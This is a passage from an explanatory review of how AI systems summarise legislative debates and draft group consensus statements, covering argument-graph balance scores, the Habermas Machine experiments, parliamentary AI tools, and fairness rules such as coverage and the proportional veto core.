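A third argument combines with that result in the same way, and so on. The total can't exceed 1, and each extra argument adds less than the one before. The strength of a point is then

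base + (1 − base) × (S − A), if S is greater than A

base − base × (A − S), otherwise

An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its base score. If another argument attacks it, it weakens and has less effect on the provision.

Suppose a provision has cameras enforce the car charge from five in the morning. One member supports it because delivery lorries pollute most at that hour. Another attacks it because cleaners have no bus before six, and a third because the cameras would record every driver. If each argument has a strength of 0.2, the support is 0.2 and the attack is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04, or 0.36. The provision's strength is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.42, which indicates slight opposition. If a summary mentions only the lorries, the strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.60, which indicates support even though the summary contains no false statement.

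Two of the study's measures use these strengths. Balance-consistency is the share of provisions whose strength is on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate. A stricter measure is the share whose strength changes by no more than 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues applied both to summaries that Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku wrote of two European Parliament debates.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
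|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Share of provisions within 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The summaries have similar BERTScores, but the graph measures suggest that all four distorted the balance of the debate and that Haiku's did so more. The clearest example comes from a resolution on the internal market and globalisation, in which one provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue and for reports to Parliament on its progress. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary contained five arguments directly supporting it and six attacking it, whereas Haiku's contained three supporting arguments and one attack.

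### Testing the graph scores

The scores depend on a model's judgement of which arguments support or attack which. Claude Haiku, which built the graphs, agreed with human coders on 68% of test pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 74% but cost more to run. The task is hard for people too. Pairs of coders agreed on 76.6% of cases, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic.

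Some of the relations in the Better Regulation example look doubtful. One of the three "supporting" arguments in Haiku's summary is that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation and keep its markets flexible yet regulated. That is not a clear reason to continue a particular programme or to report on it. The only "attack" is that the report might worsen inequality by helping large companies, which is a criticism of the resolution in general. A careful coder could have marked either pair as unrelated.

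The formula also gives only 0.64 for a provision with three supporters and one attacker, all at their base scores. The rest of the 0.89 must come from arguments that strengthen or weaken those four. In the transcript, an argument can support or attack only earlier arguments. The team dropped this rule for summaries, so arguments there can support each other in a circle. Some of the rise could therefore come from how the team built the two graphs. The formula gives 0.47 for the eleven direct arguments in Sonnet's summary, the same as for the full debate, although the published score is 0.54.

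Long debates pose a further problem because both totals approach 1 as arguments accumulate. If 45 arguments supported a provision and 15 attacked it, all at 0.2, its strength would be just 0.52. A summary that kept three supporters and one attacker would preserve the ratio, but it would give the provision a strength of 0.64 and fail the stricter test. A strength near 0.5 can mean that the arguments were balanced or that there were many of them. In a sample of seven provisions from the second debate, four had a strength of 0.50.

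Balance-consistency is especially sensitive to small changes when a provision's score in the debate is close to neutral. One provision moved from 0.50 in the debate to 0.52 in Sonnet's summary, which fails if the original score was exactly neutral, while another moved from 0.60 to 0.90 and passed.

With base scores of 0.15 or 0.25, some of the figures changed, but Sonnet still scored higher than Haiku on balance-consistency in both debates. However, four summaries of two debates from 2006–2008 are too few to rank models, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers agree with the scores. For now, the graphs are more useful for finding possible omissions than for grading summaries. An evaluator can look up a provision whose strength changed sharply, read the arguments behind it, and decide whether the summary left out something important.

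### Tools already in use

PSA Parliaments, a network of scholars who study legislatures, reports that parliaments increasingly use AI to transcribe, translate, classify and summarise documents. Some of these tools are open to the public, such as Archibot, which the European Parliament and Anthropic announced in October 2024. It helps people explore more than two million official documents dating back to 1952, according to Davies (2024), in *An AI tool is making the European Parliament's history easier to understand*. Other tools serve members, such as Senad, an Arabic-language research assistant in Bahrain's upper house, which is described in the Inter-Parliamentary Union bulletin *Innovation tracker issue 26*. The European Parliament is also building EPGenAI Hub, an internal platform that will give members and staff access to several companies' models. The platform is meant to stop them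 pasting draft laws into public chatbots, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*.

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance Legislative Engagement* (Combaz, Mas and colleagues, 2024) is an account of two civic projects by their developers. One is MAPLE, a volunteer-led platform that helps people in Massachusetts follow bills and send testimony to the state legislature. In 2024 its team was developing bill summaries with GPT-4o. Bills often insert text into existing law or delete text from it, so the team gave the model the relevant laws as well as the bill.

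Even so, GPT-4o sometimes reversed the meaning of a bill. One bill would have removed an organisation from the list of bodies exempt from the law on public meetings, so that the law would apply to it. The model frequently reported that the bill would add an exemption, even after the team had improved the prompt. A word-overlap score probably would not reveal this error, because the correct and incorrect summaries would share most of their words. Massachusetts has no official plain-language summaries to compare against, so the team reviewed the output by hand.

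MAPLE's developers also experimented with summarising testimony, which poses the same problem of balance as summarising a debate. Their system retrieves relevant submissions and cites them in its answer. Readers would have to search the archive themselves to find any submissions it missed, but MAPLE archived only 480 pieces of testimony in its first year, few enough for a determined person to read.

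The other project is Panoramic, from the French company Make.org. It answers questions about France's citizens' convention on the end of life, which produced at least 40 hours of discussion and reports averaging more than 90 pages. Each answer links to its sources, including the exact moment in the video. Make.org spent considerable time identifying the speakers in the transcripts, which is necessary for attributing arguments correctly. It used automated tests to find large errors and human reviewers to refine the answers. Combaz and colleagues report that 40% of visitors clicked on something, but give no figure for how often the answers were right.

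They also warn that people tend to trust summaries blindly once a model takes over the tedious work. They argue that if a model gives more space to ideas that were common in its training data, the outcome of a deliberation could depend on the model's training instead of on the arguments people made.

ParliamentRAG, a public tool for the Italian Chamber of Deputies, has a fuller evaluation. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes the tool, which is designed to report the position of each of the chamber's ten parliamentary groups on any topic. It searches 40,416 speeches and writes a section for each group, or states that it found no evidence. Giving every group a section regardless of its size is another standard of balance.

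To prevent misquotation, the tool has its language model, GPT-4o, insert a marker that identifies a passage in the transcript instead of writing the quotation itself. Ordinary software then copies the passage into the answer. In tests on 15 topics, all of the tool's quotations matched the record, compared with 95% of those from Google's NotebookLM, which ran on the newer Gemini 3. The method guarantees only the quotations, so the sentences around them could still misstate a group's position.

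Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, made 67 blind comparisons of ParliamentRAG and NotebookLM. They rated their overall satisfaction at 4.24 out of 5 for ParliamentRAG and 4.27 for NotebookLM. They tended to prefer ParliamentRAG's coverage of sources and NotebookLM's writing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. ParliamentRAG's search had also helped select the passages NotebookLM used, so the test could not compare how well each system finds relevant speeches on its own.

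ParliamentRAG's choice of speakers may threaten faithfulness more than its quotations do. For each group, it picks the member with the highest "authority" on the topic as the group's main voice. The authority score reflects the member's profession, education, committee work, past speeches, bills and offices held. This makes sense for finding a party's expert on pensions, but it may hide disagreement within the party.

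People who took part in a debate are well placed to notice when a summary misrepresents them. Make.org plans to let participants in its online discussions approve or amend an AI-written summary before it becomes final. In a committee of ten, a member would quickly notice if the summary attributed someone else's view to her or left her out. Participants would be less reliable judges of balance, because many would feel that their own argument deserved more space.

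## Group statements and the data needed to learn to write them

A group statement has to be acceptable to the group's members, whereas a summary has to be accurate. This difference affects how developers test group statements and what data a model needs to learn to write them.

The committee of ten might produce any of these invented texts about the car charge:

| Text | Example | When it succeeds |
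|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Seven members want the charge because it would clean the air. Two object to the cost for shift workers, and one objects to the cameras." | It reports accurately what the members said. |
| Compromise | "The charge will start at seven in the morning instead of five." | Each side gives something up and settles for the result. |
| Majority resolution | "The committee approves the charge." | More members vote for it than against it. |
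| Group statement | "We want cleaner air, but not at the expense of low-paid night workers. We would accept a charge that gives them a discount, if the council deletes camera images within a day." | The members themselves say they accept it. |

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, distinguish a good summary, which is based on accurate information, from a consensus statement, which is based on the opinions of the particular people trying to agree. They point out that earlier work on summarising opinions had relied on third parties to judge the results, rather than the people who wrote the opinions.

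A group statement can contain a compromise, as the example does, but it doesn't have to. All ten members might endorse "We all want cleaner air, but we disagree about whether cleaner air justifies the cameras" without conceding anything. A majority resolution can pass by seven votes to three and settle the matter even if the three reject all of it, whereas a group statement settles nothing until the members decide what to do with it.

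### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind describe the Habermas Machine in the *Science* article *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. The members never talk to one another. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

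1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. Most people give both a position and a reason.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model, built from a much smaller Chinchilla, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
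4. The software holds an election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group.
5. The members rate and rank the statements they receive, and a second election, using their real rankings, picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine then generates revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques.
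7. The members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes.

The reward model learned from people's rankings, which the team split into pairs. It gives every statement a score for every member, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the member is to prefer one to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

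If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the choices people made.

The elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose the machine has three drafts for the committee. The first supports the charge alone, the second adds a discount for night workers, and the third adds both the discount and a time limit on keeping images. The reward model predicts these rankings:

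| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supporters | Charge alone | With discount | With discount and time limit |
| Three supporters | With discount and time limit | With discount | Charge alone |
| Two worried about cost | With discount | With discount and time limit | Charge alone |
| One worried about cameras | With discount and time limit | With discount | Charge alone |

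The draft with only the discount has the fewest first choices, but it beats each of the others by six to four, so it wins. When no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of pairwise wins. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which is useful because a language model often writes the same thing twice in slightly different words.

The member worried about cameras would now have a reason to write a critique, because the winning draft ignores her. The next set of drafts might include a time limit that the four supporters don't mind. (The experiments used groups of up to five, but the arithmetic is the same for ten.)

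Bakker and colleagues' 2022 system, the machine's predecessor, also used Chinchilla and a reward model, but it chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement instead of using an election. The designers later doubted this approach because, as they explain in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, it assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

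Participants preferred the earlier system's best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. In 40.8% of the rounds where the question had divided the group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Bakker and colleagues generated some statements without showing the model everyone's opinion. The members whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, but rated the writing quality about the same. This suggests that the model was using the group's opinions rather than just writing something anyone would agree with.

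### What the experiments found

The 2024 project involved 5,734 participants in the UK. These were its main comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | Members preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44% |
| Revised statement against initial statement | 1,692 in 349 groups, recruited in three cohorts | Members preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort |
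| Revision that used the critiques against one that did not | 245 in 50 groups | Members ranked the one that used them higher |
| Reading other members' opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement within groups did not change |

The machine beat the human mediators by a modest margin, but they were motivated amateurs rather than professionals. In each group of six, Tessler and colleagues picked one participant at random to mediate, gave them instructions, and promised a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and longer statements tended to do better. Members' stronger endorsement of the machine's statements remained after the team controlled for length. The machine took only seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

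Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated both kinds of statement. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarising. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the machine scored higher. The ratings support the narrower claim that the machine was better at keeping the writer's opinion out of the text.

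The evidence that critiques help is stronger. People might prefer a revised statement simply because they have put work into it, so the team ran an experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine wrote some of the revisions without using them. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, which effort can't explain because everyone had written critiques. The difference remained after the team controlled for length.

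### Whether people moved closer together

To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked group members before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a proposal, such as "Taxes are too high". Group agreement is the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 and an evenly divided group scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

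The comparison group, whose members read and rated one another's opinions, showed no such change. The article's summary describes them as having "directly exchanged views", but they did not hold a conversation. The experiment therefore shows that mediation brought people closer together than reading and rating opinions did, but it did not compare mediation with ordinary face-to-face discussion. The mediator also may not need to be a machine, since in an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

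Greater agreement is not always a good sign. If one dissenter in a group of five switches sides, a split of three to two becomes four to one and the score rises from 20 to 60, whether she was persuaded or tired of arguing. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%. The team checked whether people moved towards the majority more often when the machine had shown them more statements leaning that way, and found no significant link. This is some evidence that repetition alone didn't pressure people into moving, but they may still have moved because they learned from the statement that they were outnumbered.

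The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for such events, found 200 participants who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without expert testimony. Group agreement rose here too, and opinion across the assembly shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change.

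Every group in the assembly discussed all nine questions, so there was no control group to measure drift in people's answers. Similar results in the larger experiments make drift an unlikely explanation for the rise in agreement. Drift is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the smaller shifts on single questions, such as the rise from 75% to 80% in support for reaching net zero emissions.

### How much the minority counted

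Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how much the minority influenced each group statement. For every question, they embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They found where each opinion and group statement fell along this line, and calculated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the statement's position.

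Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and this rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The weight probably rose because the first statement appealed mainly to the majority, so the minority had more to criticise and the revision moved towards them. The outside raters would not have seen this effect, because the experiment with human mediators had no critique stage.

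The measure is fairly rough. An opinion's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the position its author had reported, so it captured less than half of the variation. A single line from "agree" to "disagree" also can't separate two objections. If a revised statement gave the committee's night workers a discount and ignored the cameras, it would move towards the opponents and appear to give the minority more weight, but the member worried about privacy would have gained nothing. Whether a minority should count for more than its numbers is a separate question about fairness.

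### Agreement as a goal

Several critics argue that a machine built to find agreement rests on a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues say they named theirs after Habermas because he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, replies that this gets Habermas wrong. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing but don't have to agree, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". A debate can make a decision more legitimate even if both sides remain opposed. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design doesn't allow for that outcome and treats its final statement as settling the matter, when democratic decisions should always remain open to challenge.

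Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that participants never argue with one another, which they call "deliberation without citizens". *Habermolt* goes further, since AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), objects that the experiments did not measure whether people came away with more respect for those they disagreed with. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the nature of a machine-generated agreement, whether it is morally inclusive, and how it affects people's autonomy.

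The designers answer much of this in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "common ground" they mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement can therefore record what the group disagrees about and set the agenda for its next discussion. They say that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject, and that it is not meant to produce binding policy. They argue that the lack of conversation gives people privacy, which lets them be frank and frees them from the pressure to please others. They accept that it may also deprive people of the trust and empathy that can develop when they meet.

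The machine does not seem to need agreement in order to work. It returns the highest-ranked statement whether or not everyone likes it, and people's views on Brexit did not shift. But its training still favours agreement. Developers rewarded statements that members endorsed, so a statement that spells out a disagreement will win only if members prefer it to a more soothing one. As a simple remedy, Zaghouani (2026) suggests in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that every draft include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Nobody has yet tested the framework this idea belongs to.

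The complaint about missing conversation is harder to answer. The members do give reasons, and they weigh a text that draws on other people's reasons, but the member worried about the cameras can't ask a supporter why the council needs to keep the images. The designers say that other people or tools should handle live discussion and that the machine should be one part of a larger process. It looks useful in that role, but using it to replace the whole discussion would leave out much of what makes deliberation worthwhile.

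A more practical worry is that a machine could win agreement by being vague. All ten members might endorse "The charge should be fair to people who work at night" and then fall out over who qualifies for a discount. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured vagueness by asking whether readers agree on how a text applies to particular cases. If x is the share of readers who think that the text permits something, their disagreement about that case is

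4 × x × (1 − x)

This measure is 0 if all the readers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If seven out of ten readers think that a nurse on a late shift would get the discount, it is 0.84. A text's ambiguity is the average of this measure over many cases.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure to data from two large public discussions and found that vaguer statements did not attract broader support, contrary to their expectation. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is mildly reassuring, but the readers were personas played by an LLM, so the finding needs to be confirmed with real people. The machine's designers still expect that very large groups could push it towards short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. People could inspect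 the statements at each stage, but this approach has not been tested.

### Whether legislative records hold the same data

The machine learned from people's judgments of draft statements. The training data came from 2,473 participants in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. For each question, the data included a participant's private opinion, several drafts on the same subject, and that participant's judgment of each draft. Later rounds added critiques, along with judgments of the revised drafts.

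These data seem to have improved the statements. The designers report that the reward model and the election contributed most to the statements' popularity, and that their fine-tuned Chinchilla models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that they had only prompted. That comparison is from 2024, and today's much stronger models might do well without fine-tuning. Another result suggests that the election adds little without a good way to predict people's preferences. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a version of the machine that used Gemma 2 9B showed no clear improvement as the number of candidate statements rose from 1 to 50. But language models, not people, rated the statements in that test.

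At first sight, a legislature produces similar material:

| What the machine learned from | Closest match in the record | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A private opinion | A speech | It is public and may give the party's view |
| A critique of a draft | An amendment | Its author may not want to improve the text |
| Several drafts for everyone to judge | Versions of a bill | Whoever controls the agenda decides which ones members vote on |
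| A ranking of the drafts | A vote | It is a single yes or no, often on party orders |

**Speeches.** A speech usually contains a position and reasons, like the opinions that participants wrote. But the member knows that voters, journalists and party leaders are listening. A councillor who privately thinks the car charge is too high may defend it in public because her party proposed it. A reward model trained on her speech would learn which drafts suit her party's case, and these may not be the drafts she would accept. Many members also say nothing, so the record contains their votes but not their opinions. In the Bundestag's three-hour stem cell debate, most of the 598 members who voted can't have spoken.

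Amendments are the closest match of the three. An amendment often gives the exact words its author wants, which makes it more precise than most critiques. Developers could collect original clauses, the objections to them and the revised clauses, and train a model to write the revision from the original and the objection. René Rhinow's withdrawal of his language proposal in Switzerland shows that objections can affect what happens to a proposal.

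Some members, though, propose amendments to wreck a bill, to delay it, or to make their opponents cast an embarrassing vote. A model can't easily distinguish these from sincere attempts to improve the bill, because a wrecking amendment may be politely worded and look reasonable. The record also rarely shows whether the people who objected were satisfied with the change, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine's data reported this themselves.

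The record also lacks votes on drafts that were kept off the agenda. In the House of Commons, the government controls most of the timetable, and the Speaker selects which amendments the House debates. If the committee's chair never puts the discount for night workers to a vote, the record will not show that all ten members might have accepted it. The missing drafts may be the ones a mediator most needs to learn about, since party leaders have little reason to allow a vote on a text that would split their own party.

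Each participant in Bakker and colleagues' study rated six drafts on the same question, which gives up to 15 pairwise comparisons. A vote on a whole bill gives only one, between the bill and no bill. Suppose the final version of the car charge has a discount that a member likes and a rule on cameras that she hates. If she votes yes, we learn that she prefers the package to nothing, but not what she thinks of either part or whether she would have preferred another version.

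Party discipline removes much of the information that remains in the votes. If the seven supporters belong to one party and its leaders have told them how to vote, we learn little more from their seven votes than from one. A reward model could predict nearly all of these votes by inferring each member's party, which models can often do from speeches. It would then score well on past votes but still be useless to a mediator who wants to know what would win over the two members worried about cost. Votes may also reflect bargains instead of opinions.

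Free votes on several options are better evidence. The first ballot on stem cells, for example, recorded each member's favourite among the three motions. A favourite is still only part of a ranking, and such votes are too rare to supply thousands of examples.

A developer can't repair these faults by combining the sources, because the reward model has to learn how a person's opinion predicts that same person's verdict on a particular draft. If the opinion is the party's, the leadership controls which drafts are allowed, and the person gives the verdict under orders, even a large number of examples will mostly teach the model how parties behave.

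A council could collect the right data itself by asking its members to write their opinions and rank several drafts of a motion. It would have to keep the opinions private, since members who expected publication would probably write them more like speeches. The designers mention negotiation over the wording of legislation as a more speculative use of their system. They also acknowledge that participants can distort the result by strategically misrepresenting their opinions.

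For most developers, ordinary volunteers are the easier source of data. Parliamentary debates could supply real questions, with arguments on several sides, to replace those Tessler and colleagues generated with a language model. Volunteers would then write their own opinions and judge the drafts. Bakker and colleagues' study involved 3,211 people and cost about £46,000, and Tessler's team has published its questions and the participants' ratings. Volunteers have no party to obey and little at stake, so a model trained on their answers might still predict the preferences of a real council's members poorly. But volunteers' rankings record what they thought of each draft, and collecting them costs so little that developers have little reason to reconstruct rankings from votes.

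## Fairness to minority positions

Members of a group who disagree rate drafts differently, so their ratings alone do not determine which draft the group should adopt. If the group chooses the draft with the highest average rating, seven delighted members can outweigh three who feel ignored. Researchers have proposed several other rules, and "fair" can mean at least five different things. In the formulas below, n is the number of members.

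| Kind of fairness | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Influence in proportion to numbers | Each faction shapes the statement as much as its size warrants | Weight of the faction's opinions in the statement = faction's members ÷ n |
| Protection of the worst-off member | The least satisfied member is as satisfied as possible | Choose the statement whose lowest rating is highest |
| Coverage | Every faction feels represented, whatever its size | Factions whose average rating reaches a threshold ÷ all factions |
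| Power to block | A minority can rule out what it most dislikes | A coalition of t members blocks a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − t ÷ n of the possible statements to it |
| Equal accuracy | A model predicts everyone's views equally well | The average gap between predicted and actual ratings is the same for every faction |

Tessler and colleagues estimated that minorities' weight in the Habermas Machine's revised statements was slightly greater than their share of the group. This is a measure of proportional influence, which ratings can't provide because they record how much people like a text, not whose opinions shaped it.

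### Three drafts, three winners

Suppose the committee of ten rates three new drafts about the car charge on a scale from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed, and members of the same faction give each draft the same rating. The coverage threshold is 3.75.

| Draft | Seven supporters | Two worried about cost | One worried about cameras | Average | Factions covered | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
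| A: introduce the charge | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.94 | 1 of 3 | 2.2 |
| B: introduce it with a discount for night workers | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.79 | 2 of 3 | 3.0 |
| C: wait a year while the council studies discounts and alternatives to cameras | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.53 | 0 of 3 | 3.5 |

A wins on average rating, B wins on coverage, and C wins under the worst-off rule. The least satisfied members under C are the seven supporters, so the worst-off rule protects whoever is unhappiest rather than minorities as such. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. If a single supporter rated C at 2.9 instead of 3.5, C's lowest rating would fall below B's, and B, which the supporters prefer to C, would win.

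In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Habermas Machine's designers write that its 2022 predecessor was tried with a range of rules, from the average to the worst-off rule, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. They add that a developer can adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices. An explicit rule at least lets members see what the developer chose.

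Coverage has a different weakness. The next table shows how many factions each draft covers as the threshold moves.

| Threshold | A | B | C | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | B and C |
| 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
| 3.75 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

Any of the three drafts can win depending on where the threshold is set between 3.5 and 4.0, even though the ratings stay the same. An evaluator should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the ratings and also report the results for higher and lower thresholds.

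How an evaluator defines the factions also matters. If software merged the three objectors into one faction, their average rating for B would be 3.53. B would then cover one of the two factions, the same as A.

### Coverage in OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used coverage to test how well LLMs' answers represent the public. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate. In the study, 1,208 Americans each answered three of 60 questions in their own words. They then rated how well answers from eight LLMs represented their perspective, and voted on statements by other participants.

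The team grouped people who voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis. A group counts as covered if its members rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across the questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores of the eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model whose answers each satisfied exactly one group would score 0.17. Counting a group as covered whenever any of the eight models' answers satisfied it would raise the score to only 0.69.

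Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that weights each group by its size. They found six viewpoints on a gun control question. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them. The weighted score penalizes a model less for omitting a very rare view, but a model can also score well by pleasing the majority.

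The models did not satisfy the majority especially well, though. Seven of the eight had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. The team suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them. Larger groups tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.25.

The team repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0. The same three models stayed on top, but the median rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, about what would result if five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. The benchmark therefore seems more reliable for identifying the leading models than for ordering the rest.

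Coverage also differs from political neutrality. Among seven models, those that people in an earlier study had judged more slanted tended to cover more groups (the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but one could arise because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral to both main parties while leaving out everyone else.

High coverage is harder to achieve in a group statement than in a chatbot's answer, because the committee has to write something its members can accept together. A chatbot can list six incompatible views and make all six groups feel represented.

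Grouping people by position can also hide minorities within a group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compares two ways of identifying a minority, using 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. The first was to ask participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The second was to use embeddings to find unusual opinions among people who took the same side or discussed the same theme. LLM summaries generally represented both kinds of minority less well, with gaps of roughly 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was at most 0.002 for people picked at random.

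The people who felt they were in the minority and the people who held rare views overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority had said that more data was needed, a view many others shared. Another had the rare idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel unusual. In the committee, one of the seven supporters might want the charge because she is blind and finds heavy traffic frightening. A statement that mentions only clean air would represent her faction but leave out her reason.

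### The proportional veto core

A rule that lets minorities block outcomes doesn't require identifying factions in advance. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed one such rule, the proportional veto core, in 1981. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues adapted it to group statements in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), where an LLM can write an almost unlimited number of drafts. They measure the size of a set of drafts by the probability that the model will write one of them.

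A coalition blocks a statement if there is a set of drafts that every member of the coalition prefers to it, and

probability of those drafts > 1 − (coalition's members ÷ n) + ε

The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. Raising the tolerance, ε (epsilon), makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, so 0 is best.

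The three objectors make up 30% of the committee. With no tolerance, they can block A if the drafts they all prefer to it have a combined probability above 70%. Suppose the mediator writes A 20% of the time, and B and C 40% each. The objectors prefer both B and C to A, and these add up to 80%, so they block A. The seven supporters and the two members worried about cost all prefer B to C, so those nine block C, leaving only B. The critical ε is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for C, the draft that the worst-off rule favours.

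Now suppose everyone's preferences stay the same, but the mediator writes each draft a third of the time. B and C add up to only 67%, so the objectors can no longer block A. The seven supporters can block B, however, because they prefer A to it and A's 33% probability exceeds the 30% they need. They can also block C, which leaves only A.

Chooi and colleagues recognise that much depends on the distribution of drafts, and say that voters need to find it broadly acceptable. They suggest using a fairly neutral model, or having the model write from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. With the second option, the model would write from a supporter's perspective 70% of the time. If all those drafts resembled A, the supporters could block everything else. The objectors would have a say only if the supporters' drafts differed, because the objectors could then rule out the ones they liked least.

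The method for finding a statement in the core is simple:

1. Ask the model for a batch of drafts.
2. Pick a member at random and ask which remaining draft they like least.
3. Delete that draft.
4. Repeat until one draft is left.

For example, suppose there are eleven drafts and each of the ten members strikes one. Three members all prefer the same eight drafts to draft A. As long as A remains, none of the three will strike any of those eight, so their three strikes must fall on A and the other two drafts, which eliminates A.

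With a large population, the number of drafts and questions needed depends on the tolerance and the desired certainty, not on the population's size. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many questions. A batch of 30 would have a 95% chance of including a suitable draft, but identifying it reliably takes far more information. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can greatly reduce this number in the worst case. Ten people could not answer so many questions, so a model would have to predict most of the answers.

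In practice, much smaller batches may be enough. The team simulated 100 voters with personas (LLMs instructed to answer as particular people) and had GPT-5 mini (2025) write a statement for each one. They gave every method only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the critical ε of each method's winning statement against all 100 voters and 100 statements. The table gives averages for three of their six topics.

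| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
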